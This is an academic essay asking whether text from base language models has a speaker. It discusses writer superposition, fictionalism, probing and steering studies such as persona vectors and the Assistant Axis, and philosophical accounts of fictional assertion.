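A claim can be settled much earlier than the identity of the writer making it. If every plausible writer would name Paris as the capital of France, the answer will be Paris however often someone regenerates it, even if one version comes from a teacher and the next from a bored teenager. Tufino gives a similar explanation to students who ask why a model is inconsistent about a secret object but consistent on textbook physics, which is that the physics problem has few acceptable continuations. A claim can therefore be stable without any one writer holding it, so a stable answer is poor evidence that somebody in particular is giving it.

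*There is no one there* draws a stronger conclusion from Zarncke's experiment, arguing that it should incline people to deny that language models are conscious. A commenter objected that a person who woke with no memory of yesterday and read in a transcript that they had picked a number couldn't name it either. This objection seems right, because the tests count against a lasting choice, and so against a settled player who made one, but someone who started afresh at every turn would also fail them. The experiment's inventor also came to think that it reveals little about consciousness.

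### Weighing the possible writers

The idea of a superposition can be put as a formula:

P(next word | text) = sum over writers of P(writer | text) × P(next word | writer, text)

One can calculate the probability that a word comes next by multiplying, for each possible writer, the probability that this is the writer by the probability that this writer would use the word, then adding up the results. For example, if a post on a parents' forum breaks off after "I'd ask about the right", the writer may be a nurse, a worried parent or a spammer who sells medicines.

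| Writer | Probability before | Probability of writing "dose" | Product | Probability after "dose" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.85 |
| Worried parent | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| Spammer | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.117, which is the probability of "dose". If the draw produces "dose", each writer's new probability is that writer's product divided by 0.117. The nurse's probability rises to about 0.85 because a nurse is much more likely than the other writers to use the word.

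The next few words can undo this. Suppose the post continues "at half price", which the spammer would write with probability 0.3 and each of the others with probability 0.001. The spammer's probability then rises from 0.02 to about 0.84, and the nurse's falls to 0.14. A reader who had pictured a nurse would have to make a similar revision.

The same numbers can describe two different situations. When the network predicts a real post during training, somebody wrote that post, and the weights are like a detective's estimate of who it was. When the network generates a new post, there is no such person, and the 0.85 for the nurse describes how the post is likely to go on rather than who wrote it. Naming the nurse as the speaker would then mean choosing the most probable of several people, none of whom wrote the post.

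Experimenters can test the formula if they fix the possible writers in advance. Suppose these are ten honest players, each thinking of a different whole number from 1 to 10. The probability of "yes" to "Is it 7?" should equal the weight of the player thinking of 7, so the probabilities of "yes" to the ten possible questions should add up to 1. A single player who picks a number before each game gives the same total. A total of 1 therefore can't distinguish a superposition from a real choice, but a total far from 1 is a problem for both.

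In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 17 models, asking each question 200 times in separate conversations. Eleven models had totals below 0.05 because they answered "no" to nearly every question. One version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, with 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20.

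So most of these models did not even behave like a superposition of players who had each picked a number. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating how likely each guess was to be right. Any one of the ten guesses is probably wrong, so a model that always gives the likelier answer will answer "no" to all ten. A base model with accurate probabilities would avoid this fault if its tokens were sampled in proportion to those probabilities, but all 17 models tested had been post-trained.

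They also tried a mind-reading trick. They asked the model to think of four numbers, repeat them to make eight, move some of them around, set one aside, and discard the others until one was left. If the model follows the steps correctly, the last number equals the one set aside, whatever the first four were. When asked for both numbers, the versions of GPT-4o gave a matching pair in at most 2.7% of trials. Llama 3.1 405B, the best model that did not write out its reasoning, gave one in 26%, while DeepSeek-R1, which does, did so every time.

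Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a lasting hidden state, but a superposition of players who followed the steps correctly would pass without one. Once the model names 4 as the last number, the only players left are those who set aside a 4, so the second answer must also be 4. The failures show that these models did not track the consequences of their own answers in the way the formula requires.

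Long games cause trouble for a similar reason. Shanahan and colleagues assume that each answer fits all the earlier ones, but GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games of up to 250 questions about the size, weight and hardness of everyday things. In the other games, its answers eventually ruled out every object on the list. The lack of a secret object can't fully explain this, because the figure rose only to 27.5% when the experimenters named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings.

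A perfect fit between a model's predictions and the formula would not show that the network represents writers. Together, the nurse, the parent and the spammer give "dose" a probability of 0.117, but so would the nurse and one other writer, each with weight 0.5, if the other writer used the word with probability 0.034. A single writer who used it with probability 0.117 would also give the same result, if this writer's later habits matched the mixture's too. A table that listed a probability for every word after every possible text could make all the same predictions without an entry for any writer.

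Shanahan and colleagues accept this. They offer the superposition as a way of describing behaviour, and take no position on whether anything inside the model represents the simulacra. Finding out whether a network has something like a variable for the writer requires looking inside it.

### Who does the pretending?

In people, pretence requires an intention to pretend. A child pretending to be a rabbit knows she isn't one and hops in order to be like one, while a rabbit that hops the same way isn't pretending. Shanahan and colleagues agree with janus that the simulator has no goals of its own, so on their account nothing in a base model could intend to play a part, though they do call role play a metaphor.

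The metaphor helps keep the character and the network apart, but it wrongly suggests that the network could drop the part and speak for itself. An actor playing Macbeth can stop to tell the audience that the theatre is on fire, and everyone understands that Macbeth is no longer talking. A base model's story may also break off with "Sorry, I can't go on with this", but the same procedure produces those words and the rest of the story, and they most likely belong to an author who interrupts stories. Shanahan and colleagues describe this as "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. They are less sure about models trained with reinforcement learning, where they think the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down.

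In fictionalist accounts of chatbots, the reader is the one who pretends. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, gives the most detailed of these accounts, and defines "chatbot" broadly enough to include any technology for generating text in an existing language. Mallory starts from the puzzle that people plainly learn things from a chatbot's output, even though it should be meaningless on most theories of how words get their meaning, because the program has no intention to communicate and follows no linguistic conventions.

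Mallory's solution draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In this theory, a prop is a thing whose properties determine what the players of a game are to imagine. Walton gives the example of cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the start of a story about three bears. Someone could enjoy the story while knowing that nobody wrote it. For Mallory, a chatbot's words are also props, and the user is to imagine that a character has said something with them. The program does not intend this, just as a doll does not intend to represent a baby.

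The chief example is ELIZA, an early program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Playing a psychotherapist called DOCTOR, it repeated what people typed and asked questions such as how that made them feel. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He saw this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was absorbed in a game and wanted privacy. People may cry over a character in a play, after all, without believing that anyone has died. If she had thought the program was a person, Mallory argues, she might have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory admits that Weizenbaum was there and may have had good reasons for his view.

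A game can also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where the town is by imagining Italy as a boot. Similarly, a reader can imagine that oldcrust52 is giving advice and learn from it that a hungry starter may smell of nail varnish remover. On Mallory's view, whether the reader should trust the advice depends on the system and its training data.

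This moves the pretence from the model to the reader. It doesn't depend on Mallory's premise that the text is literally meaningless, since a reader can imagine a baker behind the words whether or not they mean something in English. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, extend the make-believe beyond the conversation. They argue that users attribute a life of its own to an artificial agent, and consider what users imagine it doing when nobody is looking.

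Fictionalism also makes good sense of twenty questions. The player imagines that the chatbot has an object in mind, but not any particular object. Stories often leave such details open. The heroine of a novel has a blood type, for example, though the text may not specify it. When the regenerated answer changes from a corkscrew to a whisk, the game has a different ending, but the player hasn't caught anyone in a lie.

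The account fits some readers of a base model's text much better than others. Someone who writes the top of a forum page and watches the model fill in the replies may well be playing a game of make-believe. Someone who finds the same page through a search engine and follows its advice to feed a sourdough starter twice a day mistakenly believes, rather than pretends, that a baker gave the advice. Mallory concedes the same about people who argue with a bot on Twitter without knowing that it is one. A programmer who uses a base model to fill in a column of postcodes probably imagines no writer at all, and nobody imagines a writer for a continuation that sits unread on a disk.

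## Does the network represent who is writing?

A person asked to continue the baking thread would probably first form an idea of oldcrust52, perhaps as a patient person who has baked for years and wants to reassure a beginner. A network might do something similar. We can't tell from its output alone, because a table of probabilities with no entry for any writer could produce the same text. So researchers have looked inside networks for states that track the writer, and some have altered those states to see whether the text changes.

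### Andreas's two claims

The best-known statement of the idea is *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. He claims that a language model, when predicting text, sometimes infers a rough and partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's likely author. He also claims that this representation affects the words that follow, much as a person's intentions affect what they write.

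One reason to expect a network to represent who is writing is that this would help it predict text. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe this, so the network can't continue the text well by relying on what most people think. It has to estimate what else someone with this belief would think.

Andreas illustrates the claims with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and sampled new ones from it. About a third of the samples fitted the first kind of author, about a third fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the kind who believe both sets.

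A simple classifier, given the network's internal state early in an article, identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for articles by the first kind of author, it produced that group's statements 89% of the time.

The paper's evidence from real text comes from an experiment published in 2017 by Alec Radford and colleagues. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units turned out to track whether a review was favourable, and its value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was good or bad. When the experimenters fixed the unit at its highest or lowest value, the network generated praise or complaints accordingly.

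It is less clear that either network represented a writer. A reviewer's attitude and the tone of the review nearly always go together, so the unit may have tracked only the tone. In the encyclopedia, the kind of author depends largely on which statements have already appeared. The evidence that a network represented a writer would be stronger if its state depended on what somebody wanted or believed even where the wording gave little indication of it.

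### Guessing who wrote a text

According to *Truesight*, an essay on LessWrong, the strongest predictor of the next token is who is writing. A tenured economist doesn't write like a high-school student, and a network that can tell them apart early in a text will predict the rest better. Pretraining should therefore reward any skill at recognising writers.

janus tested this skill on the base version of GPT-4. The prompt was a comment from an online discussion followed by the words "comment by". When Gwern Branwen had written the comment, the model gave about 92% of its probability to tokens that begin Branwen's name. When the researcher Beth Barnes had written it, Barnes's name got about 6%. Even that was roughly 1,100 times the probability the name got after a comment by somebody else. The weaker base model davinci-002 did far worse with the same prompts.

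The prompt did not mention LessWrong, where the discussion took place, but janus reports that only people who comment there got substantial probabilities. Another user pointed out that Branwen, who had posted more than 11,000 comments on the site, was an easy case.

Assistants have since shown the same skill on a much larger scale. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had published those reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also identified the username behind 31% of the recent Reddit comments it was given.

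Success at naming an author depended heavily on how much of that person's writing the model had probably seen in pretraining. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 92% of stories by writers it described as very familiar, but none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. Much of the skill is therefore memory for particular people's prose, which would not help with a writer like oldcrust52, who matches nobody in the corpus.

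These tests also prompt the network for a name. A network that can supply one after "comment by" may not infer the name when a prompt stops mid-comment, or may not use it to choose the next word. Testing whether information about a writer affects ordinary continuations requires examining those continuations.

### Continuing as a particular person

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* compares how well seven base models and their post-trained versions write one person's next turn in a conversation. The conversations include Reddit threads and logs of people talking to chatbots. The base models continued the text, while the post-trained ones got an instruction to continue as the user.

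The main measure, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when two collections of text are harder to tell apart. On the Reddit threads and both sets of chatbot logs, the base models' text scored between 0.95 and 0.97 when compared with what people had written. The post-trained versions scored substantially lower, and their eight attempts at each turn were more alike than the base models' attempts.

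One example comes from a travel-planning task in which a person with a private list of wishes talks to a helper. The helper opened by asking how the person was. The human participant and the base model both said they were doing well and thanked the helper. The post-trained model said it was good and immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Over the whole task, post-trained models mentioned an average of 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per turn, depending on the model, while people mentioned 0.9 and base models 0.9 to 1.2.

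The base models did not do better in every comparison. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B matched how often people ask for things, give information and so on at least about as well as its base version did. Base models also sometimes went off topic or stopped keeping to what the person wanted in a long conversation.

MAUVE compares whole collections of text, so shuffling a model's replies into the wrong threads would not change the score. A high score therefore shows that the base models write like the population of Reddit users, but not that they represent any one user accurately.

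Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, ties a base model more firmly to one person, though an invented one. Kang prompts the model with an open question such as "Tell me about yourself" to generate a long life story, then puts the story at the top of a new prompt, adds questions from an opinion survey and lets the model continue. After Kang matched the stories to the demographics of a real survey panel, the models' answers were closer to the panel's than answers from earlier methods, which mostly list a person's traits.

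A life story implies a lot about its narrator that it doesn't state, and the answers seem to draw on this. But Kang changes only the prompt, so the results show that information about a writer passes from the prompt into the continuation, but not what form it takes inside the network.

### Reading a sender's purpose

As a network processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact, such as the writer's native language, from the activations alone.

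Chess is a convenient place to start because every player has a rating. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studies a network trained only to predict the next character in game records, without the ratings. A probe on its activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 much better than a probe on an untrained network did. The players are in effect the writers of these records, and estimating their skill helps predict whether the next move will be good.

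Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looks for something closer to Grice's subject, the purpose behind a message. In Kwon's examples, people share something they have made. One sender rarely shows their work and is proud of this piece, while another asks for blunt criticism. Both messages end with the same words, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The probe is used to predict, from only the activations at the end, whether the sender wants recognition or an evaluation.

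Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening and always tested the probe on wording that was not in its training data. A classifier that used only which words occurred was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The probe was right 99% of the time on the base versions of both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, so this information can't have come from post-training.

The senders of these messages more or less say what they want, so the probe may be detecting a summary of what they said. Kwon made the task harder by leaving the wish unstated. A sender might mention that the birdhouse is a present for their mother, or that it is going into a portfolio. Probes still identified the purpose 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the words alone. But Kwon reports this harder test only for post-trained models, so the evidence for base models is limited to purposes that the sender has made fairly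 plain.

### Changing the text from inside

A probe shows that someone can read a feature off the network's activations, but the network may not use that feature when it predicts the next word. Similarly, a thermometer on an oven door shows how hot the oven is, but moving its needle does not change the oven's temperature.

Steering tests whether the network uses a representation. While the network generates text, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction or vector, to its activations and check whether the text changes as they expect. Radford and colleagues did much the same when they fixed the value of their sentiment unit.

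Kwon's results show that a model doesn't always use what a probe can read from it. On the post-trained Qwen2.5-3B, the probe identified the sender's purpose every time at its best layer, yet when a sender only wanted recognition, the model offered unrequested feedback in 35% of its replies. Steering cut this to 2%, and none of 48 random directions of the same size had as large an effect. But steering barely helped at the layer where the probe did best, and Kwon had to search the later layers for one where it worked.

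Random directions changed the replies as much as the learned one did for a different pair of purposes, wanting sympathy and wanting a solution. Kwon ran no steering tests on base models. The experiment also concerns two people, since the purpose is the sender's but steering changes the reply. In that respect, the effect is similar to a listener understanding what someone wants and acting on it.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did steer base models, using copies of Olmo 3 7B saved at 17 points during training. A base model won't reliably obey an instruction to be cruel, so they wrote a description of a man named Alex who means to cause harm, and had the model continue a passage about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. To get a vector for "evil", they averaged the activations over continuations in which Alex was clearly cruel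 and subtracted the average for continuations about a harmless Alex. They also made vectors for flattery, rudeness and humour.

Adding a trait's vector while the model continued neutral prompts made that trait more common in the text. This worked from about 0.22% of the way through Olmo 3's pretraining, long before the mid-training stage, which includes instruction data. The effect of the "evil" vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, but the humour vector had hardly any effect even at the end of pretraining.

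Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished assistant, which was replying to users in its usual chat format rather than telling stories. This is evidence against the possibility that the vectors, which come from passages about Alex, capture only how stories about cruel people tend to read. Something in the vectors evidently carries over from a character described in the third person to whoever is producing the reply.

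### The Assistant Axis

The clearest evidence about the "I" of a base model's text comes from *The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026). They first had three post-trained models each play 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, while answering the same 240 questions. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies. The roles differed most in how much they resembled the models' ordinary assistant character. The paper defines the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to that character.

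For one model, Gemma 2 27B, the researchers also ran the base version over the replies that the post-trained version had written. The main differences among the roles were nearly identical in the two versions. So the base network had already learned to sort characters in this way, although so far the researchers had only read its activations.

Lu and colleagues then steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis they had found in the post-trained models. The prompts were openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", which put the text in the first person without specifying who is writing. They collected 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength.

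As Lu and colleagues steered towards the assistant end of the axis, the writer was more often a therapist, a consultant or in another supportive profession, and less often someone with a religious or spiritual purpose. The writer also mentioned friendliness and kindness more in self-descriptions. They conclude that the axis begins as a representation of helpful human types, and post-training adds the association with being an AI.

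These results indicate that a change inside a base model can alter what kind of person seems to have written its text. This supports both of Andreas's claims, at least for broad types of writer. The experiment does not show that the network settles on one individual, and the twenty-questions tests give reason to doubt that it does.

Post-training may change how the characters relate to one another. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) examined this in Gemma 3 4B, a post-trained model, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express activations as combinations of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. The model answered emotional messages as itself and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy.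 Separately, it wrote short stories.

All four characters kept features of the assistant. When researchers strengthen one of these features, the model comforts users and validates their feelings. That feature was active in at least 99.5% of each character's replies. All but one of the features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in no more than 2.2% of the stories.

Danilov and colleagues also found two features that distinguish immersed writing from the assistant's usual manner. When they suppressed these features, the text read like an assistant trying to play a character, and it often opened with a typical assistant preamble.

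Some of the overlap between the assistant and the four characters may come from the task, since all of them were answering upset users and the people in the stories were not. Still, the finding suggests that a post-trained model has something of a persistent character even when it plays a dog. Danilov and colleagues did not test a base model, but because a base model has not been trained to favour one character, its text would probably resemble the stories more than the role-play.

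### The detective and the letter

If a network represents a baker who wants to reassure marta_k, that does not mean that the network wants to reassure her or is telling her anything. Similarly, a detective might study an anonymous letter and work out that its writer is a retired schoolteacher with a grudge against the parish council. The detective may be right in every detail, and may even predict what the next letter will say, but the schoolteacher is still the one who wrote the letters. This comparison would fit well if probes were the only evidence.

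But the detective's notes have no effect on the letters, whereas a base model's representation of a writer helps produce the words. Andreas makes this point in his second claim, and the steering experiments on base models support it. A fairer comparison would be a detective who uses the notes to forge the next letter, and who really is writing.

A forger, however, has a purpose of their own, such as drawing out a suspect, and tries to achieve it by pretending to have the schoolteacher's purposes. The steering experiments show that representations of a character's traits affect the text, but they don't show anyone using the character for a separate purpose.

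One network can also produce opposite texts. Radford's network generated praise for a product with its sentiment unit at one extreme and complaints with the unit at the other. If producing the words were enough to make the network the speaker, it would be both recommending the product and warning people off it. Andreas says the encyclopedia network as a whole clearly isn't an agent with something to communicate, because it has no consistent view from one article to the next. On this account, the beliefs belong to the particular authors the network models.

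Experiments on chess show how much a network can differ from the person it models. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that takes a position and a player's rating and predicts the move a person with that rating would make, including mistakes. They chose positions where it predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. They then trained probes for 172 features of a position, such as threats to particular pieces.

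The probes were about 96% accurate whatever rating the network received. When it predicted a beginner's blunder, it still represented the kinds of threat that beginners overlook. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation into a move. At the lowest ratings, the proportion of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, which suggests that the representation already contained most of the information needed for good play.

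Maia-2 predicts moves rather than text, but base language models show a related gap. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, these models make many typical human errors, but usually less often than people do, because it is hard to get them to "unknow" what they know. The network can therefore contain knowledge that its character is supposed to lack, and some of that knowledge affects what the character says.

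The reply to the detective comparison is partly right, because a representation of a writer's aims can have some of the same effects in a base model that an intention has in a person. But the aims represented are those of the baker, the therapist or the reviewer, and they change whenever the text implies a different writer. The representation is therefore better evidence for the simulated writer as a candidate speaker than for the network.

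## Can a simulated writer be the speaker?

The baker oldcrust52 has a manner, some opinions about sourdough and perhaps a rough counterpart in the network's activations. A speaker must also be able to assert, warn or promise, and it is not obvious that someone who exists only in a text can. Philosophers faced the same difficulty with characters in novels before language models existed.

### What Sherlock Holmes asserts

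Sherlock Holmes tells Dr Watson, when they first meet, that Watson has been in Afghanistan. Within the story, this is an assertion. Holmes puts it forward as true, Watson can ask how he knows, and Holmes would look foolish if he were wrong. Holmes and Watson are fictional, so the conversation never took place. Arthur Conan Doyle wrote the sentence, but he was not informing his readers of anyone's travels.

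In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), the American philosopher John Searle argues that a novelist pretends to perform illocutionary acts, mostly assertions. The novelist acts as if performing them but doesn't mean to deceive anybody, unlike an undercover policeman who pretends to be a gangster. Writers and readers share conventions that suspend the usual commitments of an assertion, which is why nobody accuses Conan Doyle of lying about Baker Street. Searle thinks a text is fiction because of what its author is doing with the words, and that nothing in the words themselves marks it as fiction.

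That takes care of Conan Doyle but not of Holmes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on fiction, counts it as a hard problem how a sentence like "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" can be true when it misdescribes the world. David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, treats such a sentence as short for one that begins "In the Holmes stories". He then says when the longer sentence is true, using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been:

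"In the fiction f, A" is true if and only if A is true in the worlds most like ours among those where someone tells f as known fact rather than as fiction.

In the nearest possible worlds where Watson's memoirs are a true record, Holmes exists and makes the remark about Afghanistan. So in the stories, Holmes asserts it. Without the words "in the stories", that claim is false, because Holmes does not exist.

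A novel can also suggest a person who is neither a character nor quite the historical author. Literary critics call this person the implied author. In *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes he will go to hell for helping Jim escape from slavery, but the reader gathers that the implied author thinks Huck is doing right. Readers infer the implied author from the book alone, so the implied author may be wise and patient even if the real author was neither. Only the real author could have defended the implied author's views about slavery to a reader who objected.

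### Pages that nobody pretends to write

A base model can produce a new Holmes story, and a reader can say what Holmes asserts in it. But if janus is right about the network, nobody was pretending to assert anything when the program generated the story. Some of Searle's critics hold that novelists perform a special speech act of storytelling rather than pretending, but somebody has to perform that act too. So on either view, the story isn't strictly fiction unless a person adopts it as fiction. Likewise, a generated news report isn't strictly non-fiction until somebody puts it forward as true.

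Lewis's account still works with a small change. Instead of worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, we can use worlds where people produced the page in the ordinary way. In the nearest of these, a baker called oldcrust52 really did answer marta_k. Sourdough behaves there as it does here, because a world with different yeast would differ from ours more than it needs to. Here, a neglected starter does smell of nail varnish remover. So according to the page, oldcrust52 asserts that the starter is hungry, and is right.

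Lewis's second version uses the worlds that fit the beliefs of the community where the fiction originated. It is harder to adapt to base models. If a model continues a medical column dated 1890, the relevant beliefs might be those of Victorian readers, but the text originated on a present-day server.

Even if the page happened to be accurate, that would not make oldcrust52 a real speaker. Lewis makes a similar point in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, in reply to the philosopher Saul Kripke, who had objected that a story could come true by accident and still be fiction. Lewis says that storytellers normally purport to tell the truth about things they know, and that this act of telling is part of the story. Some real detective might by chance have done everything that Holmes does, but the stories would still not have come from a doctor who watched him do it. Likewise, suppose that a real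 oldcrust52 posted the same advice in 2011, on a forum that never entered the corpus. The generated page would match what that baker said, but the baker would not be its speaker.

Even if we take a page at face value, how much its simulated writer asserts varies from page to page. Suppose a prompt gives the title "Lemon drizzle cake" and a list of ingredients, and the continuation reads "Last updated 3 June 2014, 09:12" and then "Bake at 180°C for 45 minutes". In the nearest worlds where this page came about in the ordinary way, a program printed the time. The site's owner might be responsible for an error in it, as a bank is for errors in its letters, but no writer told anyone when the page changed. Somebody in those worlds wrote the baking instructions, though we can tell almost nothing about them from the page except that they wrote a recipe. Some philosophers think that a novel with no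 visible narrator still has a hidden one, but even if they are right, it would be strange to add one to a timestamp. The simulated writer therefore can't be the speaker of everything a base model produces.

A forum thread has the opposite problem. Suppose a third user, nils_b, joins the baking thread to say that a starter like that once made him ill and that marta_k should throw it out. marta_k thanks them both and promises to report back on Sunday. The page now has three speakers, two of whom disagree. Readers don't usually imagine an implied author who arranged the disagreement, so nobody in the thread speaks for the thread as a whole. marta_k may keep the promise if the run continues to a post dated Sunday, but if it stops at the footer, the question stays open. Either way, marta_k owes the report to two other users of a forum that doesn't exist, and nobody owes it to a real reader who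 comes back on Sunday.

### Linda, David and the volleyball

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is mainly about assistants. It holds that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. They illustrate the claim about pretraining with a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. David has been seeking the same job for months, so he sends a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance. Marks and colleagues find it sensible to talk about what Linda and David believe and want.

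David's reference shows why it is hard to avoid talking about a simulated writer's beliefs and aims. A lukewarm letter may contain no criticism of Linda, but David means the company to gather that she is the wrong choice, and relies on it to understand why a referee would hold back. A reader can't describe what David does with the letter without crediting him with beliefs and aims. The same is true of Holmes, but nobody infers from this that Holmes has told them something. Talk of David's aims makes him a speaker in the story, where the company is his audience.

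Another example, about mistakes, counts against treating the simulated writer as the speaker. A character in a story states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. In the second case, the mistake isn't really the character's. Similarly, Conan Doyle moved Watson's war wound from the shoulder to the leg between two books, and readers blame Conan Doyle rather than Watson's memory. When a simulated chemistry teacher gets a boiling point wrong because the network never learned it, the mistake isn't really the teacher's either. Someone who asserts something has to answer for it, but the explanation for this error lies entirely outside the teacher.

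Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, go further and argue that some simulated characters plausibly have minds. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. On this view, a pattern is real if describing it captures the data more efficiently than listing every detail, and a thing has beliefs and desires if ascribing them predicts its behaviour efficiently, accurately and robustly. Keeling and Street explore what follows from this theory of mind without defending it, and they leave open whether the characters are conscious.

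Being predictable in psychological terms isn't quite enough for a character to have a mind, as Keeling and Street's example of a Dungeons & Dragons game shows. Roberta plays a ruthless queen, and Callum plays a bard named Cadenza. Callum can predict what the queen will do from her desire to keep order at court. But he could predict it equally well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her beliefs about how the queen behaves. That explanation involves only the two players' minds, instead of four minds counting the characters'. It also still works when Roberta does something so out of character that Callum stops the game to complain. Keeling and Street conclude that the queen has no mind of her own.

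Wilson, the volleyball with a painted face that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*, is at the other extreme. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and each separately predicted Wilson's behaviour from its supposed moods, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing to correct either of them. By contrast, two users who wrongly expect a character in a chat to refuse a request will both be corrected by the same reply. Keeling and Street also find no unified mind in the model that could play Roberta's part, which leaves the character as the best place to locate the beliefs and desires.

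They think the character exists only in an interaction that a model sustains with a user or another model. Until then, a character that the network could produce is "merely potential". Taken at face value, this excludes David, as well as oldcrust52 on a page that someone generates but never reads.

Their reasons don't support such a sharp distinction, though. Two people who read that David has waited his whole career for the job would probably make the same guess about the reference, and they could check it by running the program. David therefore passes the test that Wilson fails. In the baking thread, one network even writes every side of a conversation. If two models can sustain a character between them, one model that writes both parts presumably can too.

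If the requirement is dropped, a base model's imitation of Holmes would, oddly, have a better claim to a mind than the Holmes of Conan Doyle's stories. The reasoning about Roberta gives no grounds for attributing a mind to the original Holmes, because Conan Doyle's own mind explains what Holmes does. The imitation has no such author behind it. Keeling and Street avoid the comparison by treating simulated characters as a separate class from fictional ones. A committed follower of Dennett might accept the result. To others, it will suggest that the usefulness of psychological prediction, which is much the same for both Holmeses, is poor evidence of a mind in either.

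Their argument is even weaker for the cake recipe. They concede that psychology may not help with a character defined only by the instruction "You are a pirate", since anyone can predict the nautical clichés from the instruction alone. Psychology may not help with the writer of "Bake at 180°C" for the same reason.

*Fictionalism about Personas* rejects realism about such characters because realism can't explain how their mental states would arise from training. It proposes instead that the model generates fictional characters, whose properties researchers should distinguish from the model's. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that Mallory's fictionalism, in which the reader imagines a character speaking, ignores the difference between an advanced chatbot and a pocket calculator. The objection has some force, because imagining a baker helps a reader predict the rest of the thread, while imagining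 a mathematician inside a calculator doesn't help anyone. But a fictionalist can agree that some props support much richer games of make-believe than others, since that richness doesn't make the game a conversation with somebody.

Suppose oldcrust52 does have a mind in Dennett's sense. People who post on forums often write for anyone who may find the page, so the baker's intended audience might include a real reader with a smelly starter. This seems the best case for a simulated writer who speaks to the outside world. The baker would have intentions, on a generous theory of what those are, but the reader still couldn't go back to the baker if the advice failed.

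### One character, ten data centres

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks chatbots give users the illusion of a lasting companion. In the passage that Keeling and Street quote, he points out that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from Virginia and the third from Texas, and ten exchanges may involve ten copies of the model. Many models also send different queries through different sub-networks. Only the written record carries over from step to step. Birch compares the illusion to a well-known animation in which viewers can't help seeing moving triangles as agents with goals.

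Birch allows that a model might have momentary mental states but argues against psychological continuity, which requires later mental states to depend on earlier ones in the right way, as a memory depends on an experience. In Birch's example, one doctor takes over from another. Keeling and Street grant that reading the clinical notes doesn't make the second doctor a continuation of the first. But if the second doctor were an exact duplicate, with the same memories and habits, they think the continuity would hold, and two running copies of one model are duplicates.

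They also think the character exists in the conversation, where its later states build on its earlier ones, and that Birch looks for it in the wrong place. For example, if a user criticises the character for being condescending, it may apologise more readily the next time. In *The Princess Bride*, several men in turn take the name of the Dread Pirate Roberts, and the pirate's career continues. Similar models could likewise take turns playing one character, as long as each can continue its psychology.

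*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that Chalmers defends lasting interlocutors by comparing them to an Amazon shopping cart. The cart also runs on many machines, and nobody concludes that it isn't real. It is a virtual object that persists and that people can reliably use. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes a model's interlocutors as virtual entities tied to the thread of a conversation, with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

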